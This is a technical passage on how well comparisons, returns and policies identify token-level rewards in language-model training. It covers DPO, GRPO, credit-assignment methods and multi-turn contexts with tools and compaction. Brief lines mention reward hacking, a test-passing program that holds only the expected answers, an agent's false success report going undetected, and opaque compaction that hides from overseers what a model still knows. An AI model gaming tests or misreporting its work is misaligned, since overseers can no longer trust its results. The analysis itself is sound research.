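Under ideal conditions, comparisons, returns and the regularised best policy all identify the same class for a fixed prompt, apart from the constant that observed returns also reveal. The odds in the comparisons give the differences between returns. Those differences determine the policy, because adding a constant to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. The policy then gives back the differences:

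r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

In the toy example, ab and aa have the same reference probability, so the difference is log(0.3655/0.1345) = 1.

The last step requires three conditions. Both β and π_ref must be known, since doubling the reward and β together leaves the policy unchanged. The reference policy must give every response some probability, because a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its score. The policy must also be the optimum, which a finite training run does not guarantee. The step from comparisons to returns requires raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

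In other MDPs, these kinds of data can differ in how much they reveal about the reward. Skalse and colleagues classify them by what they leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. The table compares their results with the case of one prompt in the token-level MDP.

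| Data | Undetermined in a general MDP | Undetermined for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | How the reward is spread over possible next states | Nothing |
| Best policy with an entropy bonus | The same spread, and shaping | Shaping |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states, and rewards in unreachable places | Shaping |
| Returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at starting states, and rewards in unreachable places | Shaping with Φ(x) = 0 |
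| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states, positive scaling, and rewards in unreachable places | Everything except the order of the responses |
| All optimal policies, with no penalty or bonus | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Everything except which tokens are best in each context |

Three features of the token-level setting remove most of the differences between what policies and comparisons reveal about the reward. First, the context and the chosen token determine the next context, so reward cannot be redistributed among possible next states, as it could if transitions were random. Second, a policy that gives every token some probability can reach every context. Third, human raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between trajectories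 with different starting states, which would show how the reward constants for different prompts are related.

Perfectly consistent raters reveal less about the size of reward differences than raters who make Bradley–Terry errors. If a rater always prefers ab to aa, we can't tell whether ab is slightly or much better. If the rater chooses ab only 73% of the time, we can infer that its reward is higher by about 1. This inference depends entirely on the assumed form of the errors, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it would not hold for many other kinds.

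Dropping the penalty also loses information. A policy optimised only for return always chooses a best response, so its choices don't show how much worse the others are. Cao and colleagues point out that such behaviour is even consistent with a constant reward, under which every action is optimal. The table gives slightly more information because it assumes that all the optimal policies are known. If none of them ever takes a particular action, the reward cannot be constant.

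### Signals that keep less of the score

GRPO standardises scores within each group, so it discards both the scale of each prompt's scores and any constant added to them. Multiplying every score by 10 and adding 3, for example, gives the same advantages. For a single prompt, its equivalence class has one more free number, a positive scale, than the class for comparisons. In the toy example, this leaves four of the six dimensions free.

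Losing the scale matters because the best policy depends on it. At β = 1, multiplying the toy scores by 10 changes π* in the same way as reducing β to 0.1, raising the probability of a correct response from 73% to almost 100%. The multiplication changes neither GRPO's advantages nor its separate penalty term, so it has no effect on training. GRPO therefore does not generally optimise for the policy that the formula for π* gives for the original scores. Normalisation also gives a group whose scores are half 0.49 and half 0.51 the same advantages as one whose scores are half 0 and half 1.

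A pass/fail check keeps even less information. In the toy example, suppose a developer privately rates ab at 0.9, ba at 0.6, bb at 0.2 and aa at 0.1, and accepts anything above 0.5. The returns are then 1, 1, 0 and 0. Swapping the ratings of ab and ba would give the same returns, as would any other ratings that put only those two responses above 0.5. You therefore can't tell from the returns how the developer ranks the responses that pass.

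GRPO's normalisation removes nothing more in this case. If a fraction p of a group passes, each passing response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing one −√(p/(1 − p)), whatever two numbers the check uses for pass and fail. At p = 0.7, these advantages are the +0.65 and −1.5 from the earlier calculation.

When the objective includes the penalty, the best policy, π*, keeps the relative probabilities that passing responses have under π_ref. These responses all have the same score, so the formula for π* multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. For example, one program may solve a task in general while another contains only the answers that the tests expect. If both pass and the second is twice as probable as the first under π_ref, it is also twice as probable under π*.

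## Can anything single out one reward from the equivalence class?

Even when every reward in an equivalence class has the same best policy, it can matter which one produced a model's behaviour. Cao and colleagues explain that people who infer rewards from behaviour often want to predict how the same agent would act in changed circumstances, and two rewards that fit the present behaviour equally well may lead to different predictions.

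Their Theorem 1 shows what information is missing. As explained above, a policy π is compatible with any value function v, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward. In a general MDP with an entropy bonus, that reward is

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the weight of the bonus, γ is the discount factor, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. Cao and colleagues prove that in a suitable MDP, the ambiguity can be resolved by a second environment, a second discount factor, or the knowledge that the reward does not depend on time or that it does not depend on the chosen action. The prefix tree does not meet the conditions for any of these.

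### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose two agents have the same reward but face different transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a set of equations relating the reward to that agent's unknown value function. Subtracting one set from the other eliminates the reward. If the environments differ enough, the remaining equations determine the value functions up to a constant. Amin and Singh had already studied this problem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for agents without an entropy bonus, whose behaviour also does not determine the scale of the reward.

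When a model writes every token itself, appending the token is the only transition. A new prompt starts a separate tree that shares no contexts with the first, so it doesn't provide a second environment. Equivalent rewards share an optimal policy for every β and π_ref, so retraining with a different β or π_ref doesn't single out one reward either.

An editing program could swap the first token in the toy example, so that choosing a leads to xb. If the reward is for choosing a, comparing behaviour with and without the program would reveal the difference between the soft values of xa and xb. If the reward is for the resulting context, the model would swap its choices and the comparison would reveal nothing. So even with a second environment, we need an assumption about what earns the reward.

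A second discount factor gets further. Let U_a and U_b be the soft values of xa and xb. They do not depend on γ, because only one token remains to be written. With β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, the log-odds of opening with a rather than b are

L(γ) = r(x, a) − r(x, b) + γ(U_a − U_b).

Policies trained with factors γ₁ and γ₂ therefore reveal

U_a − U_b = [ L(γ₁) − L(γ₂) ] / (γ₁ − γ₂).

For example, compare the last-token reward with its shaped version that has Φ(xa) = 5. At γ = 1, the probability that the model opens with *a* is 50% under both rewards. At γ = 0.5, it is still 50% under the last-token reward but 92% under the shaped reward, because the 5 arrives immediately and only half of the later −5 counts.

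Two of the three free numbers remain, one for each position. Adding 3 to both first-token rewards and subtracting 7 from all four second-token rewards changes neither policy.

Longer responses leave more freedom in choosing the reward. For three-token responses that start with a, we can add 1 to the first-token reward, subtract 3 from every second-token reward, and add 2 to every third-token reward. The discounted changes sum to zero at both γ = 1 (1 − 3 + 2 = 0) and γ = 0.5 (1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0).

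To count the free numbers in general, suppose two rewards fit both policies. By Theorem 1, their difference equals w(s) − γ₁w(s′) for some function w and also w̃(s) − γ₂w̃(s′) for some function w̃, both zero at finished responses. Then, for every next context s′,

w(s) − w̃(s) = γ₁w(s′) − γ₂w̃(s′).

If only one token remains, s′ is finished and both sides are zero. In every other unfinished context, the left side is free, and its value constrains the next contexts through the equation. The prompt has no parent to constrain it, which adds one more free number. The total is one more than the number of contexts with at least two tokens left, so three-token responses over a and b have four free numbers instead of seven. For long responses, about 1/A of the original free numbers remain.

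This method also poses a practical problem because it needs a second model, trained on the same reward with a discount factor other than the usual 1. Cao and colleagues warn that such equations can magnify errors in the estimated policies. With factors of 1 and 0.99, for instance, dividing by 0.01 multiplies any error in the difference between the log-odds by 100.

### Rewards that ignore the time or the action

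In a task with a fixed end, an agent's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward, while its earlier choices also depend on rewards from later steps. If the agent can reach the same state at different times and the reward function does not change, comparing its choices in that state can separate the effect of the immediate reward from that of later rewards.

Cao and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent can move from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. A path with seven state visits can include A, B and C 3, 2 and 2 times; 3, 3 and 1 times; or 4, 3 and 0 times, respectively. These three sets of counts are linearly independent, so the paths provide enough equations to find the unknown number for each state, up to a constant.

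In the prefix tree, a context's length gives the time, so any reward that changes over time is a fixed function of the context. Assuming a fixed reward therefore excludes nothing. The tree also fails the necessary condition in their Theorem 3, which requires that the agent be able to return to its starting state, because a model can't return to the bare prompt once it has generated a token. When the agent can't return, adding a constant to all rewards in the starting state changes no decision.

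A reward might instead depend only on the agent's state, as when a robot earns a point for being in a certain room, however it got there. In many MDPs this requirement excludes some rewards, and some policies are inconsistent with every reward that meets it. In the prefix tree, however, the next context records the chosen token, so a reward of 1 for writing b in context xa is also a reward of 1 for reaching xab. Every token reward can therefore be written as a reward that depends only on the state, as long as finished responses can carry rewards.

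For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues' Corollary 4 gives a test of whether such a reward is identifiable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states. In the toy tree, xaa and xab are linked through their parent xa, and xba and xbb are linked through xb. No chain joins the two pairs, because each context has only one parent, so the reward is not identifiable up to a constant. For example, adding 5 to the rewards for arriving at xaa and xab and subtracting 5 from the reward for arriving at xa leaves every return unchanged.

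### The prefix tree as a graph

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two levels of identifiability. At the weak level, behaviour determines the returns of trajectories that start in the same state, up to a constant. At the strong level, it determines the reward of every state and action, up to a constant. The paper proves that the weak level always holds for an agent with an entropy bonus, deterministic transitions and a single starting state. Text generation from one prompt fits this description.

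For the strong level, Kim and colleagues draw a graph whose points are state-action pairs, with arrows from each pair to those that can follow it. The graph is coverable if, from some starting pair, there is a number of steps after which the agent could be at any pair. When every pair can be reached from every other, coverability is necessary for the strong level, and it is sufficient if the episodes are long enough. In that case, the graph is coverable exactly when the lengths of its cycles have no common factor above 1. One action that leaves the state unchanged is enough to meet this condition, so they suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's rewards in a maze should let the mouse stay where it is.

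A language model cannot stay in the same state, because every token, even a blank space, lengthens the context. The prefix tree has no cycles, and each pair of context and token can occur at only one position, so the graph is not coverable. This alone does not rule out strong identifiability, because coverability is only a sufficient condition in graphs where an agent cannot always return to an earlier state. Kim and colleagues leave the exact condition for such graphs open.

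Another of their results does settle the question. It uses a table with a row for each complete trajectory and a column for each state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the pair occurs in the trajectory. Without discounting, a weakly identifiable reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the number of independent rows equals the number of columns. The toy example has four responses and six pairs, so it has two fewer independent rows than columns. The two missing equations correspond to the free potentials Φ(xa) and Φ(xb). Responses of H tokens give A^H rows and A + A² + … + A^H columns, so the condition fails whenever a response has more than one token.

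### Assumptions that select a reward

Requiring the whole score to fall on the last token selects one reward, up to a constant for each prompt, because shaping keeps every earlier reward at 0 only if it gives all unfinished contexts for a prompt the same potential. But that requirement is an assumption about the form of the reward, and no observation of responses supports it over the alternatives.

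Using the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) means setting v to 0 everywhere. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards assume that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. That is equivalent to assuming that the value function is constant, and so that the agent is myopic. A model that optimized only the next token's implicit reward could behave exactly like one that optimized the last-token reward over the whole response.

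Restricting the reward to a few features can also single out one reward. Zhong and colleagues assume in their theory that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the context and token. In the toy example, suppose the only feature is 1 when a token differs from the one before it and 0 otherwise. The comparisons then give it a weight of 1. If the feature is instead 1 when a token repeats the one before it, the weight is −1, so ab has a return of 0 and aa a return of −1. Both rewards fit every comparison, so the choice of feature determines whether we describe training as rewarding variety or punishing repetition.

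Merging prefixes brings back some of the repetition that the tree lacks. Suppose the vocabulary is a and b, responses have three tokens, and a token's reward after the first position depends only on that token and the one before it. Contexts that end in the same token then count as one state, and writing a after a leads back to the same state. There are six rewards, two for the opening token and four for later tokens. Comparing whole responses determines these rewards up to two constants, one for the opening token and one shared by all later tokens. In the full tree, which has fourteen token rewards, the same comparisons leave seven free numbers. However, the merged reward can't express every score, such as one that gives a bonus only when the third token matches the first.

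### Spreading the score over the response

Since the mid-2020s, researchers have developed many ways to give tokens rewards before the end of a response, mainly to speed up learning. These methods address credit assignment, the division of responsibility for an outcome among the choices that led to it. Some of these rewards stay within the original equivalence class, while others change the returns or let a token's reward depend on later text.

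DPO's implicit reward is in the equivalence class if the trained model is exactly optimal. When the original reward comes only at the end, the implicit rewards up to an unfinished context s sum to V(s) − V(x). Rafailov and colleagues call this token reward an advantage function and interpret the low values on the altered words in their summary as evidence that DPO can learn credit assignment. The example supports only the claim that the low values fell on those words, since other ways of dividing the score among tokens fit the comparisons equally well.

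Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), by Zhong and colleagues, uses these values as a training signal. It first trains a model, π_dpo, with DPO. PPO then trains a separate model, with β₁ log(π_dpo/π_ref) minus the usual penalty as the reward for each token. The last token also receives a conventional reward model's score. If the reward model and π_dpo agreed perfectly about the responses, the combined return would be a multiple of the reward model's score plus a constant. RTO therefore strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, so its reward falls outside the original equivalence class.

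On Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, RTO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. PPO had 19.5% and DPO had 17.4%. RTO differed from PPO in several ways at once, since PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO combined a 1-billion-parameter one with the DPO model.

A further experiment varied only the placement of the reward. RTO's win rate was 27.0% with rewards on individual tokens, 23.8% with them moved to the end of each sentence, and 21.1% with them all moved to the end of the response. The three versions give every response the same return, so they belong to one equivalence class. Zhong and colleagues also subtracted the response's total implicit reward at its last token, which leaves the return equal to the reward model's score. This is true shaping, with the running total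 of implicit reward as the potential of an unfinished context and 0 as the potential of a finished one. Its win rate was 27.5%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the timing of the rewards.

Chan and colleagues had proposed a way to get token rewards with less computation in the same year. A typical reward model calculates attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the model's internal representation of the text. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them to divide the final score among the tokens.

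The ABC paper argues that its method is potential-based shaping, with the score times the accumulated weights as the potential. But both the score and the weights come from the finished response. The paper's notation defines this as the response that the current policy would write from the given prefix, yet a policy that samples its tokens can finish the same prefix in many ways. The proposed potential is therefore not a function of the context.

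This can change which behaviour PPO favours, even though the token rewards still add up to the score. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, which is correct if a choice cannot affect earlier rewards. Suppose ab scores 1 and aa scores 0.6, and the last token has a weight of 0.1 in ab and 0.9 in aa. After an opening a, the second token receives 0.1 if it is b and 0.54 if it is a. The other 0.9 for ab goes to the opening token, where it can't influence the second choice, so PPO would learn to write aa, the worse response.

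The method did not have this effect, at least in their experiments. The table shows the average reward during training for ABC, the usual last-token reward, and an even split of the score over all tokens.

| Task | Model | ABC | Last token | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
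| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the highest reward that ordinary training achieved. The difference for summaries is within the reported uncertainty. In dialogue, an automated judge preferred ABC's responses to those from last-token training 69% of the time. However, the even split, which uses no information about which tokens mattered, achieved most of ABC's gain in average reward in dialogue. It also kept training stable on long film reviews, where runs with the last-token reward often failed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from receiving some reward earlier.

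### Later token rewards

Zhong and colleagues report that Cui and others used implicit rewards in 2025 to improve reasoning. There, implicit rewards act as process rewards, which evaluate the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. Other process rewards come from a separate model trained to score the steps. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), some recent work has returned to outcome rewards because process rewards are costly and susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the intended task well. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) also avoids a separate reward model and derives credit from distances between the language model's internal activations over spans of text.

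Other methods from 2026 keep a learned reward but divide it differently. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns a positive weight for each token and divides it by the sum of the weights in the same part of the response. A later token can therefore change an earlier token's share, as in ABC. Because the weights are positive, good and bad tokens also get rewards of the same sign, a limitation Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

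*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts with an existing process reward model and estimates how much its score would change if a neutral token replaced each token in turn. One forward and one backward pass through the model approximate this change for all tokens. In the reported experiments, training with the resulting token rewards reached the best accuracy of outcome-reward training in a third to a quarter of the steps. The method depends on the quality of the process reward model. That model's scores need not add up to the outcome reward, so the token rewards are not guaranteed to stay in the original equivalence class.

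GRPO gives every token in a response the same combined advantage, even when training uses several rewards. A database query, for example, may be rewarded for being correctly formatted, running without errors and returning the right data. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) calculates the probabilities of the response's tokens with and without information about what a given reward checks, then concentrates that reward's advantage on the tokens whose probabilities change most. A wrong column name then receives most of the blame for a failed query, and the formatting tags receive most of the credit for correct formatting.

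### Why equivalent rewards can differ in learning speed

The RTO experiment shows that rewards in the same equivalence class can produce quite different results with the same training method. This should not happen in PPO with an exact critic, as the earlier example with Φ(xa) = 5 showed. But a real critic starts with errors, and these matter more when λ is small.

The earlier toy model writes b after a with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses evenly. Suppose its critic still predicts 0 for every context. With λ = 1 and the last-token reward, the average estimated advantage is 0.9 for opening with a and 0.5 for opening with b. Both are positive, so each update tends to favour whichever opening the model sampled. Shaping the reward with the true values as potentials (0.7 at x, 0.9 at xa and 0.5 at xb) changes these averages to 0.2 and −0.2. The contrast is greater at λ = 0, where the last-token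 reward gives either opening an estimate of 0 until the critic improves, while the shaped reward immediately gives exactly 0.2 for a and −0.2 for b.

A good potential therefore supplies information that the critic would otherwise have to learn. In RTO, this information comes from a DPO model that has already learned from the comparisons, which may help explain why RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. Chan and colleagues attribute ABC's speed to less variable estimates of the return, and they found that the critic's error fell in dialogue training. GRPO with one score per response gains nothing from shaping, because it uses only each response's total reward and ignores any constant added to it.

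### What a token's score measures

An implicit reward depends on the reference policy as well as on the original reward. Suppose that in the toy example π_ref already writes b after a with probability 0.9, while everything else, including the original reward, stays the same. At the new optimum, the implicit reward of that b is only 0.07, compared with 0.38 under the uniform reference. The opening a now has an implicit reward of 0.14 instead of 0, because the reference policy is more likely to finish it correctly.

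Particular words can also score highly without any training on a reward for them. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts, one stating that a user preferred the morning and one leaving the preference empty. The differences were concentrated on tokens related to the preference. This resembles the pattern in the altered job summary, but here only the prompt changed.

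Under stricter conditions, a comparison of token probabilities does measure how a token changes the odds of success. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) takes the ratio of a token's frequency in a given context among responses that later succeed to its frequency among those that later fail. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of this ratio equals the change in the log-odds of success when the model writes the token. In the toy model with exact probabilities, 64% of successes and 17% of failures open with the token *a*. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.35, which is also the increase in the log-odds as the chance of success rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

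The equality depends on using probabilities from actual successes and failures, which adding a text labelled "correct" to the prompt does not guarantee. Even when it holds, the equality describes how a token affects this policy's chance of success. It does not show that the model values the token for its own sake, since an opening *a* in the toy model only raises the chance of finishing with the right pair.

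Token scores can also change considerably during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), a model learns how much credit to give each token as it trains on comparisons. In one test, the fifth of tokens with the most credit early in training overlapped only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end. The original DPO method's scores also moved closer to their final ranking during training, but the overlap among the highest-scoring tokens remained limited. A ranking of tokens from one checkpoint may therefore reflect the stage of training as much as the comparisons the model was trained on.

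## What changes when users, tools and memory systems write part of the context?

So far the model has written every token after the prompt, so its own choices have determined the next context. But a user's reply in a conversation, or the output of a command that a programming agent runs, adds tokens that the model did not choose. The context still grows by appending, but the transition at the end of a turn becomes a probability distribution P(o | s, a) over the text o that could follow the model's last token a in context s. The transition stays deterministic with a calculator that always returns the same result for the same input, but most users and websites can respond differently to the same input.

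The standard training objective doesn't account for how users, tools and memory systems add to the context. Wang and colleagues write it as an average over prompts from a fixed dataset, so no reply can influence which prompt comes next. Rafailov and colleagues base their theory on deterministic appending, in which each token the model generates is added to the end of the context, and leave conversations and agent tasks to future work.

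### One choice and a coin flip

Suppose the model writes only the first token of the toy response, and a tool chooses the second by tossing a fair coin. The return is still 1 if the tokens differ. The expected return is 0.5 whether the model writes a or b, so with a uniform π_ref the best policy chooses evenly. If the reward is reversed, so that matching tokens earn 1 and different tokens earn 0, both expected returns are still 0.5 and the best policy is the same, so nobody could tell from the policy which reward produced it. Comparisons between transcripts would distinguish the two rewards, because Bradley–Terry raters prefer ab to aa 73% of the time under the original reward and 27% under the reversed one.

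Skalse and colleagues call such a change a redistribution. It alters the rewards for particular next states but preserves their average, E[ r(s, a, s′) ], for each state and action. The reward has to depend on the next context s′ here because the model's token alone does not determine the score. Their general results imply that knowing the best policy is not enough to tell the original reward from a redistributed one, while comparisons of whole trajectories are enough if the two rewards differ on outcomes that can occur.

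The coin-flip example has four returns, one for each transcript. The policy determines only the difference between the average return after a and the average return after b, which leaves three degrees of freedom. Comparisons determine three differences, so only one degree of freedom remains. When the model wrote both tokens itself, the policy and the comparisons left the same freedom.

In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues state that policies and comparisons become equally informative if the reward cannot depend on the next state. This is true if the episode ends with the coin flip, but not if the model writes another token afterwards. Suppose the reward rises by 5 for every token that could follow aa and falls by 5 for every token that could follow ab. The rewards still depend only on the current context and token. The comparisons between the two branches change, but the policy doesn't,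 because the reward changes cancel on average before the flip and are the same for every available token after it.

The argument behind DPO also fails in the coin-flip example. In aa and ab the model wrote the same token in the same context, so the implicit reward of its own tokens is identical. DPO would therefore predict that raters prefer each transcript 50% of the time, but they prefer ab 73% of the time.

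Including the tool's token in the calculation creates a different error, because the formula for π* then treats the coin as if the model could influence it. Suppose that β = 1, writing a returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, and writing b always returns 1.6. The expected return after a is 1.5, so the best policy writes a 47.5% of the time. The formula for complete responses overvalues a at log(0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e³), about 2.36, which raises the probability of a to 68%.

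### When the odds change

Redistribution does no harm while the tool's output probabilities stay the same, because every reward in the class still has the same best policy. If the tool starts writing b 90% of the time, the expected returns of a and b become 0.9 and 0.1 under the original toy reward, and the best policy opens with a 69% of the time. Under the reversed reward, which fitted the old behaviour equally well, the best policy opens with a 31% of the time.

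Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transition probabilities change, one can pick any expected reward in the new environment and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the original policy perfectly. For example, a return of about 125 for ab and −124 for aa averages 0.5 under the fair coin and 100 under the new odds. The result requires a reward that can depend on the next state, and it applies to any data that the Q-function determines. In practice, a reward inferred from an agent's behaviour with one version of a search engine may be of little use for deciding what the agent should do with the next version.

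Error-free comparisons become less useful too. When the model controls every token, knowing the order of the responses is enough to find the best one. When chance affects the outcome, the sizes of the differences between returns also matter. Suppose writing a gives a return of 0 or 1 on a coin flip, and writing b gives a certain return c. A consistent rater ranks the three outcomes in the same order whether c is 0.4 or 0.6, but a has the higher expected return when c is 0.4, and b does when c is 0.6. According to Skalse and colleagues, preferences between gambles would supply the missing information, determining the reward up to shaping and a positive scale for everything the agent can reach.

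### Constants that steer a conversation

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt x leave a constant f(x) undetermined. This is harmless when prompts come from a fixed dataset, because every policy then receives the same average of f. But once an earlier reply affects which prompt comes next, policies can receive different averages, so f can change how they rank.

Suppose that the model answers x with a or b. After a, the user asks the follow-up question x₁, and after b, the follow-up x₂. Each follow-up has a one-token answer that scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the first reply itself earns nothing. With β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, both follow-ups have a soft value of 0.620, and the model opens evenly. In general, the log-odds of opening with b are

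V(x₂) + f(x₂) − V(x₁) − f(x₁),

where V is the soft value before adding the constants. All the rewards in this table fit the same single-turn comparisons:

| f(x₁) | f(x₂) | Probability of opening with b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the constant in a reward model's scores for that prompt, but the model still learns some value for it. If it gives higher scores to all answers to simple questions, training on the sum of scores favours replies that lead users to ask simple questions. This is the same error as adding 5 at xa without subtracting it at the next token. In single-turn training, x₁ is a starting state, so changing its constant doesn't change which answer is best, but in the conversation x₁ is an intermediate state, and raising every score after it changes the value of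 reaching it.

Adding the same constant to the scores for all prompts can still change the model's behaviour if its replies affect how long the conversation lasts. Suppose reply a ends the conversation and reply b leads to one follow-up with a soft value of 0.620. The model then opens with b 65% of the time. Adding 2 to every score raises this to 93%, because the bonus counts twice in the longer conversation. Subtracting 2 lowers it to 20%. A developer who recentres a reward model's scores may therefore change how readily the language model ends a conversation, even though every comparison between answers stays the same.

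Comparisons of whole conversations from x would determine the difference between f(x₁) and f(x₂). If a rater compares a conversation that ends with the right answer to x₁ with one that ends with the right answer to x₂, the preference depends only on that difference. Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons between fragments of trajectories, including ones with different starting points. Unlimited comparisons between fragments determine the reward of every possible step exactly, since a rater can compare a single step with doing nothing. This requires raters to judge a fragment by the rewards inside it and ignore where it leads, which may be hard when the fragment is half a conversation.

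A developer can also train on each turn separately. GRPO would then remove the constants, but the first reply would receive no credit for a later success it made possible.

### Two file systems behind one transcript

The coin in the toy example stands for anything the model cannot predict, including facts that are already settled. For example, a programming agent might list the same directory and read the same two files on two computers. A configuration file it has not read is correct on one computer and contains an error on the other. The two transcripts have identical tokens, but the next test will pass on the first computer and fail on the second.

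This is partial observability. The environment has a state z, here the complete contents of the disk, and the agent sees only the observations that its commands return. For the agent's history h, the probability of the next observation is

P(o | h, a) = Σ P(z | h) P(o | z, a),

where the sum runs over the possible disks. The full history is still a Markov state for the agent's decision problem, even though it leaves the environment's state uncertain.

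A model can look up a fact that is already settled but hidden from it, unlike the outcome of a random event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a tool has already picked a or b at random, and the model earns a reward of 1 for writing the other token. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. If the model can run a command that reveals the tool's token but reduces the reward by 0.1, running it first earns 0.9. This behaviour is easy to express when the state is the full history, because the contexts after the command's two possible outputs are different states and the model can act differently in each.

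The probabilities P(z | h) depend on which computers the agent works on. If half of the training machines have a faulty configuration file but only 5% of users' machines do, the same transcript has different odds of success in deployment than in training. The transition probabilities between contexts change even though the tools do not, so the warning about inferred rewards in a new environment also applies here.

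The reward can also depend on facts that aren't in the transcript. An automatic check might run tests on the final disk and give different scores to two agents with identical transcripts. The expected score given the transcript still exists, and a policy's expected return depends only on that expected score. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about random rewards in general, and note that it doesn't hold for objectives that depend on risk. A person who compares transcripts without inspecting the disks may rate a false report of success as highly as a true one.

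### When the context is no longer the full history

All of this assumes that the model can read the whole record. Long tasks often exceed the context window, and developers then delete or summarise earlier text.

In the toy example, if the model again writes both tokens but the system erases the first before the model writes the second, the contexts xa and xb become the same context. The expected reward for writing b there equals the probability that the erased token was a, so the shortened context has no reward function independent of the policy. The expected reward is 0.9 if the policy writes a first 90% of the time, and 0.5 if it writes a first half the time.

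With β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, the highest achievable objective falls from 0.620 to 0.5, and the model's best policy is to write both tokens at random. Without a penalty, it can still get a reward of 1 every time by always writing a and then b. A fixed policy can replace memory here because it determines what the model wrote earlier. The model could not recover a user's forgotten instruction this way.

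Defining the state as the complete log together with the shortened context restores the Markov property. The policy then sees only part of the state, and whatever was cut from the context is hidden from the model, even though it is the model's own past, just like the contents of a file it hasn't read.

### Summaries and deletions in current systems

According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation page *Compaction overview*, Claude models can replace the older turns of a conversation with a summary that Claude writes. This saves space and keeps the active context small, which matters because the quality of responses falls as conversations grow. In the automatic version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, Claude writes the summary when the input passes a set number of tokens. On later requests, the system drops everything before the summary and continues from there.

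When a summary replaces earlier text, each context no longer has only one parent, as it would in a prefix tree, because two different histories can lead to the same summary. The argument that any response score is a Markov reward then no longer holds. For example, a poem might earn a point for returning to its opening image, but if the summary reduces the opening to "the poem begins with a landscape", the last context doesn't show whether the final line earned that point. When the model writes the summary, the summary is also a series of actions, and the quality of later work depends on what the summary keeps.

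Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an example in which summarizing shrinks a conversation approaching 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. Under the default instructions, the summary should include the task, the current state of the work, discoveries and failed approaches, next steps, and any promises made to the user. The page advises against this kind of summary for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables.

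A system can also delete parts of the context by rule. Once the input exceeds a threshold (100,000 tokens by default), the system replaces the oldest tool results with a note that it has removed them, keeping the three most recent tool uses. The developer's own copy of the conversation stays complete. A researcher reading this copy may see a file's contents at step 10 and conclude that the model ignored them at step 80, although the model could no longer read them by then. To know the state at a given step, the researcher needs the input the model received then.

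OpenAI's compaction feature for its GPT models produces an encrypted item that carries forward important earlier information and reasoning. OpenAI's documentation describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The server removes older context and continues generating, so a reader of the visible messages cannot check what information the model still has. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports this kind of provider-run compression in its evaluation software, so evaluators reading their transcripts can have the same problem.

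Memory files store information outside the context. Anthropic's context-editing system can warn Claude before deleting tool results, so that Claude can save what it needs and read it later. A file's contents are part of the environment's hidden state until the model reads them. Two conversations with the same tokens give the same next-token probabilities even if their files differ, but a command to open the file returns different text. If the files last beyond one conversation, a response can also influence later tasks, and the usual average over independent prompts leaves out this effect.

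### Reasoning that the transcript does not show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These tokens are part of the context while the model writes the answer, but they may be missing on the next turn. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Opus 4.5, says that Anthropic's system automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. Two conversations with the same visible messages but different private reasoning can then end up with identical contexts that no longer include the reasoning behind the earlier answer.

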